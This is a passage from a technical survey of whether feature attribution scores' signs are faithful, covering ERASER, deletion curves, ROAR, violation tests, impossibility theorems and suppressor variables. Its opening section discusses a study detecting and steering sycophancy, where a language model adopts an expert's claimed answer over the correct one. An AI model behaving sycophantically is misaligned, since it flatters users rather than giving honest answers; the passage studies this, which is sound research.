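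The objection to the net index is partly sound, because the index divides by a sum that can be close to zero. If the expert text has scores of +5 and −4, and the question has +4 and −4.9, the net totals are +1 and −0.9. The expert's share is then 1/0.1, or 1,000%, while the positive-only share is 5/9, or 56%. Comparing the two net totals directly would also avoid this problem. An index that separates two groups of answers better is useful for detecting sycophancy, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the model's computation.

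The argument from punctuation is weaker, because words with little content also received large positive scores. In one example, the opening word "The" scored 101.1, three times the score of any other token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first token had the highest score in 37.4% of responses. Partly for this reason, Nguyen and colleagues exclude the introductory text from the index, but they keep positive scores on function words elsewhere.

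If scores on punctuation are noise, removing the negative scores makes longer passages seem more important. For example, the scores of twenty commas, half +1 and half −1, add up to zero, but they add up to 10 if only the positive ones are counted. This bias probably doesn't explain the difference between sycophantic and correct answers, since the prompts have similar lengths in both groups, but it affects comparisons between parts of a prompt.

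The negative scores might also reflect real effects. Punctuation can change which words the model attends to and can carry information from earlier words. Deleting or replacing the negatively scored tokens would help distinguish these effects from noise, but Nguyen and colleagues' analysis describes only which tokens had negative scores.

The choice of target may also hide the most interesting evidence against the model's answer. Suppose the expert claims that the answer is A and the model correctly answers B. The claim should count against B, but integrated gradients are computed only for B's logit. If the claim raises A's logit and leaves B's unchanged, its words score zero. Using B's logit minus A's as the target would give them negative scores, but the positive-only index would discard those scores.

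Nguyen and colleagues also used the five highest-scoring tokens in sycophantic responses to construct a change to the model's hidden vectors. The change reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations, in the best case from 96.1% to 25.1%. These reductions are weaker evidence about the scores than they appear, because a model that always chose the same letter would match the expert about 25% of the time. The rate after the change was exactly 24.3% in three configurations, across two different models, as would be expected if the models had started giving a fixed answer regardless of the question.

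Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would avoid the unstable ratio without hiding opposing evidence. In the example with the 1,000% share, the totals would be +5 and −4 for the expert text, and +4 and −4.9 for the question. Positive-only scores would be 5 and 4, suggesting that the question supported the answer almost as much as the expert text did, although the question's net effect was to oppose it.

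## How faithfulness is measured, and how the measures treat signs

The correct attributions for a real model aren't known, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Usually they change the features with high scores and measure how the output changes. The tests use different standards of correctness. Many ignore signs, or give different results depending on whether features are ranked by signed score or by absolute value. How much a method's measured faithfulness falls when its negative scores are dropped therefore depends partly on the test.

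### Removing the highest-scoring words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two widely used measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the whole text, 0.3 without the selected words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, because they mean that the model needed the selected words and that those words were nearly enough on their own. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

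Deletion and insertion curves, which *RISE* (2018) introduced for images, work in smaller steps. With f as the probability of the class, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) defines them as

deletion(k) = f(x with the top k features set to a baseline),

insertion(k) = f(x with all the other features set to the baseline).

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly, so the area under the deletion curve should be small and the area under the insertion curve large. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts one area from the other to get a single score.

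All these measures use the model's response to missing features as the ground truth. This favours perturbation methods, which compute their scores from the same kind of response. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the evidence that people had marked, which indicates plausibility rather than faithfulness.

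Deletion and insertion scores also depend on the baseline, meaning the values that replace missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice. Suppose a heat map correctly marks a black dog as the evidence for "dog". Painting those pixels black hardly changes the picture, so the map scores poorly, but painting them grey would remove the dog.

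### One attribution, two curves

Consider a model that adds up the contributions of three features, +3, +1 and −2, so that f = 2. The exact attribution is simply these three numbers. We can remove the features from the highest signed score to the lowest, or from the largest absolute score to the smallest:

| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
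| Signed score (+3, +1, −2) | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Absolute size (+3, −2, +1) | 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Average over random orders | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last column averages the drop from 2 over all four stages. Signed order gives the lowest possible curve for an additive model, because each step removes the most positive feature left. A single-signed method that got every size right would still score 1.50, because it would rank the features by size.

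A method that gives the size of each contribution but not its sign can even do worse than random removal. If the contributions are −3, +2 and +2, the output is 1, and removing the largest feature first raises it to 4. Averaged over zero to three removals, the drop is −0.75, compared with +0.50 for random orders. DeYoung and colleagues note that a negative comprehensiveness would be counter-intuitive if the selected words were really the reason for the prediction. Here the sizes are correct, and the result is negative only because the signs are missing.

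Sufficiency can also be negative, which means the kept features alone give a higher output than the full input does. In the first model, keeping only the +3 feature removes the feature that opposed the output, so the output rises from 2 to 3 and the sufficiency is 2 − 3 = −1.

Ranking features by the absolute value of their attributions works better than ranking them by signed value when a test removes the least important features first and gives higher scores for smaller changes in output, as in the second test by Ali and colleagues. In the first model, removing the feature with the smallest absolute attribution first changes the output from 2 to 1, while removing the one with the most negative attribution first changes it from 2 to 4.

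Researchers differ in whether they rank tokens by signed value or by magnitude. DeYoung and colleagues take the highest values, while Madsen and colleagues, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define signed scores but rank tokens by magnitude. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) complain that papers often omit this detail and that readers can often learn it only from the code. Without it, a comparison between signed and single-signed methods is hard to interpret. Ranking all methods by magnitude as well would show how much of a signed method's lead comes from its signs.

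### Comparing scores with leave-one-out

Another kind of test uses leave-one-out effects as the ground truth and correlates the attribution scores with them. Leave-one-out itself gets a perfect correlation if it replaces removed words the same way the test does, and methods that credit redundant words get lower correlations.

Taking absolute values changes the result here as well. In the first additive model, the leave-one-out effects are +3, +1 and −2. For a single-signed method with scores of 3, 1 and 2, Kendall's τ is 0.33 with signed effects and 1 with their absolute values. Jain and Wallace compared absolute values, so a missing sign can't explain attention's low correlations in their experiments, though it could in a signed comparison.

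A signed correlation combines errors of size and direction in one number, whereas the violation test by Liu and colleagues checks the signs separately.

### Retraining after removal

When removing features lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be the unnatural input rather than the lost information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which is meant to separate the two. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The paper used five training runs for each attribution method and level of removal. On artificial data, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features had been removed, when the removals reached the informative ones.

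ROAR measures whether the removed features contained information that a new model can't get elsewhere, which isn't the same as whether the original model used them. Suppose reviews contain both "superb" and "brilliant", and the original model relies only on "superb". An attribution that marks "superb" is correct, but it would get a poor score because a new model could use "brilliant" instead and stay just as accurate. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed.

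Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their Recursive ROAR masks some of the highest-scoring words, retrains the model, computes new scores and then masks more words. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", "brilliant" can score highly once "superb" is masked. They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, using LSTMs with attention and the transformer RoBERTa. Each method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

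Retraining takes a lot of computation, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar object that it also leaks the correct label. With signed scores, this could happen if the test masks the words that support the correct label. Favourable reviews then lose "superb" and keep "dull", while unfavourable reviews keep "superb". The new model could learn that "dull" indicates a favourable review and stay accurate. The attribution would then get a low faithfulness score because its signs were correct.

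ROAR also gives better scores to blurry heat maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the maps' ROAR scores. Blurrier maps consistently scored better on three image datasets, and the same pattern appeared in a variant called ROAD. A likely reason is that a network can fill in a single missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a whole missing patch. Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, would benefit from this whether or not they are faithful.

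### Models trained to accept masking

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid retraining by preparing the model for masked tokens during its initial fine-tuning. They leave half of each training batch intact and, in each text of the other half, mask a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%. Hase and colleagues had a similar idea but masked a fixed number of tokens, whereas the tests need every level of masking.

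The new training, which masks tokens at random, didn't reduce accuracy on complete texts in any of 16 datasets. With every token masked, models with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models with the new training did not. A statistical test on the hidden vectors also found that texts masked in order of their tokens' scores looked in-distribution for the new models. This test matters because an explanation picks out particular words, not random ones.

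To score an attribution method, Madsen and colleagues mask the top words, recompute the scores and repeat until the text is fully masked. The result is the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the method, in per cent. A negative value means that the method did worse than random. They tested signed and absolute versions of the same methods on short film reviews (SST-2) and an artificial question-answering task (bAbI-2):

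| Method | SST-2, signed | SST-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Gradient×input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |

The gradient's L2 norm, which has no sign, scored 12.2 on SST-2. Integrated gradients therefore looks more than twice as faithful as the norm when its signs are kept, but only slightly more faithful when they are dropped. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether comparing signed with absolute scores is fair.

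Comparing how well a method does with and without its signs also roughly indicates whether the signs are useful. Leave-one-out did three times as well on SST-2 with its signs as without them. Gradient×input did better than random when it ranked words by the size of their scores alone, but worse than random when it used the signs too. The sizes therefore contained some information about importance, but the signs apparently made the ranking worse.

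Madsen and colleagues also report a relative score, on which an explanation gets 100% if masking words in the order it ranks them immediately reduces accuracy to the level of a fully masked text. Signed leave-one-out reached 171% on SST-2. Accuracy can fall below the fully masked level when the test removes only the words that support the right answer, because the remaining words push the model towards the wrong one.

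Perturbation methods have a clear advantage in this test because the model has been trained on masks like theirs. A beam search for the most damaging masking order scored 56.4 on SST-2, the best result. That makes it the most faithful method on SST-2 by this definition, but it was also the only one that optimised the measure directly.

The results apply to the specially trained model, so a company would have to deploy that model to benefit from them. The method also relies on masked language models, which already learn to fill in missing tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the approach to pretraining, with an 8-billion-parameter model that learns by reconstructing masked text. The paper defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of changing the input and if those changes are of a kind that appeared in training. The second condition makes a measured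 effect more meaningful, but it doesn't determine whether to rank words by sign or by size.

### Keeping words at random

Soft perturbation tries to avoid unnatural inputs by removing words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. The standard versions, by Zhao and Shan, are Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Soft-NS keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC does the reverse, so high-scoring words usually disappear. If D measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those for the original text,

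Soft-NS = max(0, D(all zero) − D(high scores kept)) / D(all zero),

Soft-NC = D(high scores removed) / D(all zero).

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average attribution scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test and so gets a better result. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132. Four gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and got between 0.086 and 0.089. Random scores looked more faithful only because the model received more of the review.

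Their correction, π-Soft-NC/NS, raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep 1.5 words on average. With α = 2, they become 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 and keep about 1.1 words, but their ranking doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. Random scores then had the lowest average π-Soft-NS for both language models tested. On π-Soft-NC, however, random scores still did better than at least two real attribution methods for each model.

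The correction doesn't help with signs. A probability can't be negative, so signed scores must be converted before the test can use them. Rescaling +3, +1 and −2 to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.6 and 0, which treats the opposing feature as the least important. Dividing their absolute values by the largest gives 1, 0.33 and 0.67, which ranks it second. The distance D is never negative either, so it doesn't show whether the answer became more or less likely, and correct signs don't raise a method's score.

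Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, uses a ReLU to keep only positive scores and achieved the best average π-Soft-NC for both models. This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because they used the same measures to choose how many layers it used for each dataset and model. For one of the models, its lead also depends on BoolQ, a question-answering dataset on which every method has unusually high values. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average for that model is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for both attention and Value Zeroing.

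A second version of the test keeps the attention weights from the original text, so it measures only the effect of a word's content, much like setting a value to zero in the one-layer model. The score that counts as faithful for a word such as "but" can therefore differ between the two versions.

### Replacing words with new text

Models that predict the next token usually aren't trained on masked text, so Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked tokens. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor replaces them with text meant to change the first model's answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. They consider a method more faithful if it needs fewer masked tokens to change the answer.

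A text counted as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, with words chosen by gradient size, 94.8% of texts with mask tokens were unnatural, compared with 1.4% to 8.3% of texts from three editors. For a version fine-tuned on the task, hardly any texts were unnatural whatever the replacement, so the benefit of using an editor instead of mask tokens depends on the model.

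With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned model, the average share of SST-2 tokens that had to be masked was 33.5% for gradient norms, 35.5% for removing one word at a time and 40.5% for gradient×input. It was 44.1% for Kernel SHAP and 45.7% for integrated gradients, about the same as the 44.6% for random scores.

The norms may do well partly because the editor can put any word in a gap, so the test measures how much influence a position could have rather than what the present word contributes. In "The acting is superb but the plot is dull", changing "dull" to "unbearable" could turn a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one. An explanation that ranks "dull" first would then do well, although "dull" already counts against the favourable verdict. The test therefore gives little information about signs.

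The poor result for integrated gradients may also reflect how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh calculated it. They used only five points on the path, while Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also divided each class's scores by their Euclidean norm before subtracting one class from the other, which can reverse a sign. If two words score 3 and 4 for the predicted class and 1 and 0 for its rival, the differences are +2 and +4. After the division they are −0.4 and +0.8. The Kernel SHAP scores were divided in the same way.

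### Why agreement between methods is not evidence

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agreement with other methods is a good reason to trust an explanation when correct scores are unavailable. It compared attention with five other attribution methods on five text datasets. For the transformer DistilBERT, agreement was low almost everywhere. On IMDb, Kendall's τ was 0.13 between attention rollout and LIME, and 0.11 between LIME and integrated gradients. We can therefore learn little about attention in particular from its disagreement with another method.

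The two exceptions were integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP (τ = 0.55) and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP (τ = 0.48). Grad-SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT, so each pair would agree even if both methods were wrong. Methods can also miss the same effects. For example, DecompX and CP-LRP both hold attention fixed, so neither captures the effects of changes in attention.

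Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful either, because two methods may correctly answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that some disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, citing a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They suggest trying several methods and asking people which explanations fit their intuition for the task. Their objection to rank correlation is convincing, but their alternative measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to establish faithfulness.

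Rank correlation also doesn't directly measure how often two methods agree on signs. Krishna and colleagues, who named the "disagreement problem", measured sign agreement separately, by taking the k largest scores by magnitude from each explanation and computing the share of features that appear in both lists with the same sign. Suppose one method scores three features +3, +1 and −2, and a single-signed method scores them 3, 1 and 2. When k = 2, both lists contain the first and third features, but only the first has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 50%. Two single-signed methods that selected the same features would reach 100%, even if half of those features lowered the output.

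## Whether the signs match measured effects

The faithfulness violation test by Liu and colleagues takes the feature x* with the largest absolute score, removes it and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*).

Removing the feature should lower the confidence if its score is positive, making ΔC positive, and raise the confidence if its score is negative, making ΔC negative. The test counts a violation when the score and ΔC have opposite signs, and a method's violation rate is the share of inputs with a violation.

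In the film review, the classifier's confidence in "favourable" is 0.62. Replacing "dull" raises it to 0.87, so ΔC is −0.25. Attention gives "dull" the largest weight, which is a violation because the weight is positive and ΔC is negative. The signed scores rank "superb" first, and replacing that word lowers the confidence to 0.17, which is consistent with its positive score.

Liu and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on eight model architectures and nine datasets, with tasks ranging from sentiment to questions about pictures. They removed features in three ways, by deleting them, by blocking attention to them, and by replacing them with a mask token (or a zero vector for an image region). The violation rates are averages over the three:

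| Scores | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × vector norm | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Gradient×input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention×gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule | not tested | 0.212 |

On the simpler models, gradient-based methods rarely gave the top feature the wrong sign. On transformers, raw attention and integrated gradients were only slightly better than random scores, and gradient×input was slightly worse. Layer normalisation, which breaks the conservation of gradient×input, may be part of the reason.

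Both transformers in the study, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about pictures, so the results don't cover text-only transformers. The simpler models worked mostly on text, so the two columns also differ in task. The task probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because integrated gradients had a violation rate of only 4% on BUTD, a simpler model that also answers questions about pictures.

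Liu and colleagues suspected that depth was responsible. They added nonlinear layers to four of the simpler text models, and on both Yelp and SST reviews violations increased for almost every method. This is better evidence than the table, because the task stayed the same while the depth changed.

### How much of the gain comes from signs

To find out why attention×gradient did so well, Liu and colleagues separated the gradient's sign from its absolute value:

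| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention×gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The paper concludes that a method must be able to identify the direction of an effect. But attention times the absolute gradient can never be negative, and it reduced violations at least as much as the gradient's sign did. Much of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a better top feature.

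The table shows the effects of feature choice and sign separately. In a model with one set of attention weights, attention×gradient and its absolute version always choose the same top feature, because they differ only in sign. On Yelp, using the absolute gradient to choose the feature lowers the rate from 0.31 to 0.15, and adding the sign lowers it to 0.02. On AG News, the choice of feature accounts for 0.21 of the total reduction of 0.25.

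The signs are still informative. The absolute version's rate on Yelp means its top feature lowered the model's confidence in 15% of reviews. Attention×gradient chose the same features but got the sign wrong in only 2% of reviews, so it gave negative scores to at least 13 of every 15 features that lowered confidence.

The gradient's sign was less reliable for the features that attention alone ranked first, where it was wrong in 16% of Yelp reviews. This suggests that signs are more reliable when the gradient is large. If so, testing only the word with the largest score will make a method's signs seem more reliable than they are for most words.

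The result for Chefer and colleagues' rule also shows that a low violation rate doesn't require negative scores. The rule sets negative products to zero, yet it had fewer violations on transformers than attention×gradient, which keeps its signs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rule combines all the layers, while Liu and colleagues calculated attention×gradient from the last attention layer only. But a positive-only method can do well because the test doesn't remove words that the method scores at zero. If "superb" gets a score of 2.1 and "dull" gets zero, the test removes only "superb", and confidence drops as expected.

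### What the violation test leaves out

An attribution can pass the test with the right sign for its top feature and the wrong sign for every other feature. Liu and colleagues found that when an input failed the test, its second-ranked feature often had the right sign. They think this is why measures that average over many features miss these failures. When they grouped inputs by violation rate for one transformer, the groups scored almost the same on four existing faithfulness measures.

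The averages for transformers support testing size and direction separately. Raw attention was better at ranking features by importance, with a correlation of 0.360 with the size of measured effects, compared with 0.131 for attention×gradient. But raw attention had the wrong sign for its top feature in 45% of cases, compared with 29% for attention×gradient.

The test also ignores the size of the effect. A top feature that changes the confidence by 0.001 in the wrong direction counts as much as one that changes it by 0.5, although a different mask could easily have reversed the sign of the smaller change.

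Finally, the test assumes that removing a word shows its true effect. If deleting a word lowers confidence but masking it raises confidence, any nonzero score for the word must fail one of the comparisons. The lowest achievable violation rate may therefore be above zero, and nobody knows by how much for the two transformers. Some violations also occur because a score correctly measures something else, such as the word's direct contribution, rather than the effect of deleting it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on changes in confidence is a limitation, and they used three replacements to reduce the problem.

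### Signs inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed checked many more signs in GPT-2 Small, but for the model's internal features instead of words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable concept. Their autoencoder had 32,768 directions for layer 7.

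SHAP scores for the added linear classifier, called a probe, correlated with how much strengthening a feature changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" (0.256), but not with the direction of the change (−0.054). The probe's raw weights did correlate with direction (0.410). The way Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated the SHAP scores may explain this difference, so the results don't necessarily show that SHAP finds important features but gets their signs wrong.

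For a linear probe, the SHAP score of feature j in one sentence is

SHAP(j) = w(j) · (x(j) − μ(j)),

where w is the weight, x the feature's strength in the sentence and μ its average strength in a set of background sentences. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and a background average of 0.1. In a sentence where it is absent, its score is 2 · (0 − 0.1) = −0.2. The score is negative because the sentence has less of the feature than average. Strengthening the feature would still make the probe's output more favourable, as the positive weight predicts. The weight therefore answers the question that the experiment asked, while SHAP answers a different one.

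Averaging makes the problem worse. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP scores over 2,000 reviews and used 100 other reviews as the background. A feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean strength in the 2,000 reviews and in the background. Since both samples come from the same dataset, that difference is mostly due to chance. The example feature scores +0.02 if its mean is 0.11 in the reviews and 0.10 in the background, but −0.02 if the background mean happens to be 0.12. We should therefore expect these scores to have a directional correlation near zero.

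The correlation with size may also have a simpler cause than SHAP's accuracy. Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened each feature in proportion to its usual strength, so they increased the usually strong features more. Those features also tend to have larger SHAP scores.

Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging problem, and their signs matched measured effects clearly better than those of averaged scores, though the relationship was still weak. In 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set each active feature to zero and compared the effect with two versions of its score. The directional correlation averaged 0.144 for the sentence's own SHAP scores and −0.311 for the scores averaged over reviews. When the probe was a small neural network, the figures were 0.094 and −0.438.

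Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known direction, either deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then checked whether SHAP scored features whose strength had changed higher than randomly chosen ones. The measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. SHAP reached 0.792 for inserted sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment, although the language model's preference moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions.

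They suggest that deletion spreads small changes over many features. The lower result for deletion may also come from scoring the edited sentence, where features that the deleted word activated may no longer be active. The insertion result is complicated by the averaged SHAP scores, which also reached 0.792 even though they are the same for every sentence. Every insertion added the same form of clause at the end, where the probe reads the features, so the edits may have changed similar features each time. This test measures whether a method finds the right features, so it provides little evidence about signs.

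These results come from one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the main comparison with ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation in any sample remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study is good evidence that researchers should test direction separately, but only weak evidence about how often SHAP's signs are wrong in language models generally, partly because the scores explain the probe instead of the language model.

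### What a positive score doesn't imply

Increasing a feature that has a positive score does not always raise the output, though people often assume it does. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this assumption can fail for any method that is both complete and linear, such as SHAP or integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

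A feature can have a negative attribution score even when increasing it slightly would raise the output. Let f(x) = x² − x, and suppose the baseline is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half. The average baseline output is 0.64, and the output at x = 1 is 0. Because the model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to be 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. The score correctly reflects that the output at x = 1 is below the baseline average, but the slope there is +1, so increasing x slightly would raise the output.

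A score of zero can be just as misleading. The function x(3 − x) equals 2 at both x = 1 and x = 2, so with a baseline of 1 the feature scores zero at x = 2, even though the slope there is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival.

The main theorem generalises this to models with many features. Suppose someone looks only at a feature's score and guesses whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. Let p be the guaranteed success rate for models in which it raises the output, and q the guaranteed rate for models in which it lowers it. Then

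p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so the score isn't guaranteed to beat chance. The proof works because a flexible model can behave in any way near the input and still receive any score, by changing its behaviour somewhere between the input and the baseline. The theorem requires the model class to include such flexible functions, as neural networks do, and the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood of the input. It doesn't apply to linear models, where a feature's slope is the same everywhere.

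The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of methods that meet its two requirements, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the inference fails for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. With n = 2 and the baseline of ±0.8, the rate is about 31%, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is always 0.8, which meets their stated conditions, the signs differ only about 2% of the time, because the function rarely changes direction between 0.8 and 1.

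Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. In almost all the tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both for the direction of a feature's effect and for whether the feature mattered locally. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were small, and none processed text.

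The theorem matters less for words because it concerns features that can take more than a few values, such as income or pixel brightness. A word in a perturbation test is usually either present or replaced by a fixed token. If only one word can change, completeness makes its score equal to its leave-one-out effect. When several can change, a complete method can still disagree with leave-one-out because words interact, as in "not bad".

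### Suppressor variables

A score can also have the right sign for the model and still be misleading about the data. Suppose the number of enthusiastic words in a film review depends on how good the film was and how excitable the reviewer is, while the number of exclamation marks depends only on how excitable the reviewer is. A model could then work out what the reviewer thought of the film by subtracting the number of exclamation marks from the number of enthusiastic words. Exclamation marks would correctly get a negative score, even though they are equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

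For a favourable review with three enthusiastic words and two exclamation marks, the output is 3 − 2 = 1. Gradient×input gives the exclamation marks an attribution of −2, and removing them does raise the output to 3. The model uses exclamation marks only to correct for the reviewer's style, which makes them what statisticians call a suppressor variable. Their negative attribution therefore doesn't mean that they are a sign of a bad review.

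Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the scores for a model of this kind. One feature contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise that is correlated with the first feature's noise. The best linear classifier gives the second feature the weight

w₂ = −w₁ · c · s₁/s₂,

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be more than twice as large as the weight on the informative feature. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does a removal test that sets a feature's weight to zero. The methods that give it zero use the statistics of the data as well as the model, for example the covariance between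 each feature and the model's output.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the correct label, so by their standard the suppressor's nonzero scores are errors. The scores are still faithful, because the model uses the suppressor. The disagreement is about what the scores are for. A developer who wants to know what the model computes needs to see the suppressor, but a doctor looking for signs of a disease could be misled by it.

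*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example of a misleading sign. Blood glucose rises with diabetes and with the carbohydrates in a recent breakfast. Suppose a patient's reading is 40 units above normal, which is how much diabetes raises it in the example. Diabetes is a likely explanation if the patient hasn't eaten, but a breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrates would account for the whole increase. For a given reading, the predicted risk therefore falls as carbohydrates increase, and carbohydrates get a negative Shapley value even though eating them doesn't protect against diabetes.

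Their alternative to ordinary Shapley values gives carbohydrates a score of zero, but it requires knowing what causes what. Scoring each feature only by its own association with the label would also give carbohydrates zero, but it would miss features that matter only together. For example, if a label is positive when exactly one of two independent coin tosses is heads, the two tosses together determine the label even though neither predicts it alone.

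Suppressors also complicate the search for shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that an image model may use a watermark to cancel unwanted variation, which could give the watermark a high score even though it contains no information about the label. Attribution can't distinguish this model from one that uses the watermark as evidence for a class.

The suppressors in the mathematical examples have no association with the label, but Wilming and colleagues don't expect this to be strictly true of real suppressors. Their derivation also covers only a linear model, so it shows that the problem exists but doesn't establish how common it is in transformers.

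### Signs relative to a baseline and a target

The natural defence of signed attributions is that critics use them to answer questions they were never meant for. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as its baseline, and that "which of two conflicting attributions is correct?" is usually a badly posed question. On this view, the score of −0.64 in the one-feature example is correct because the output is 0.64 lower than the baseline average, but readers should not treat the score as a slope. The negative score for exclamation marks is likewise true of the model's output and should not be taken as a fact about reviews.

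This is a good defence of the calculation, but it considerably narrows what users can conclude. A lender could correctly report that an applicant's income raised their predicted risk compared with the average applicant. The applicant would probably take this to mean that earning more would help, which doesn't follow. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor feature may have no effect on the real outcome, even if it changes the model's output.

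A sign's meaning can be unclear even when the baseline and target are stated. Leave-one-out and Shapley values give "bad" in "not bad" opposite signs, even with the same target score and the same empty text as the baseline, because they treat the interaction between the two words differently. The averaged SHAP scores in GPT-2 Small also had a stated baseline, but a different sample of 100 background reviews could have reversed many of their signs.

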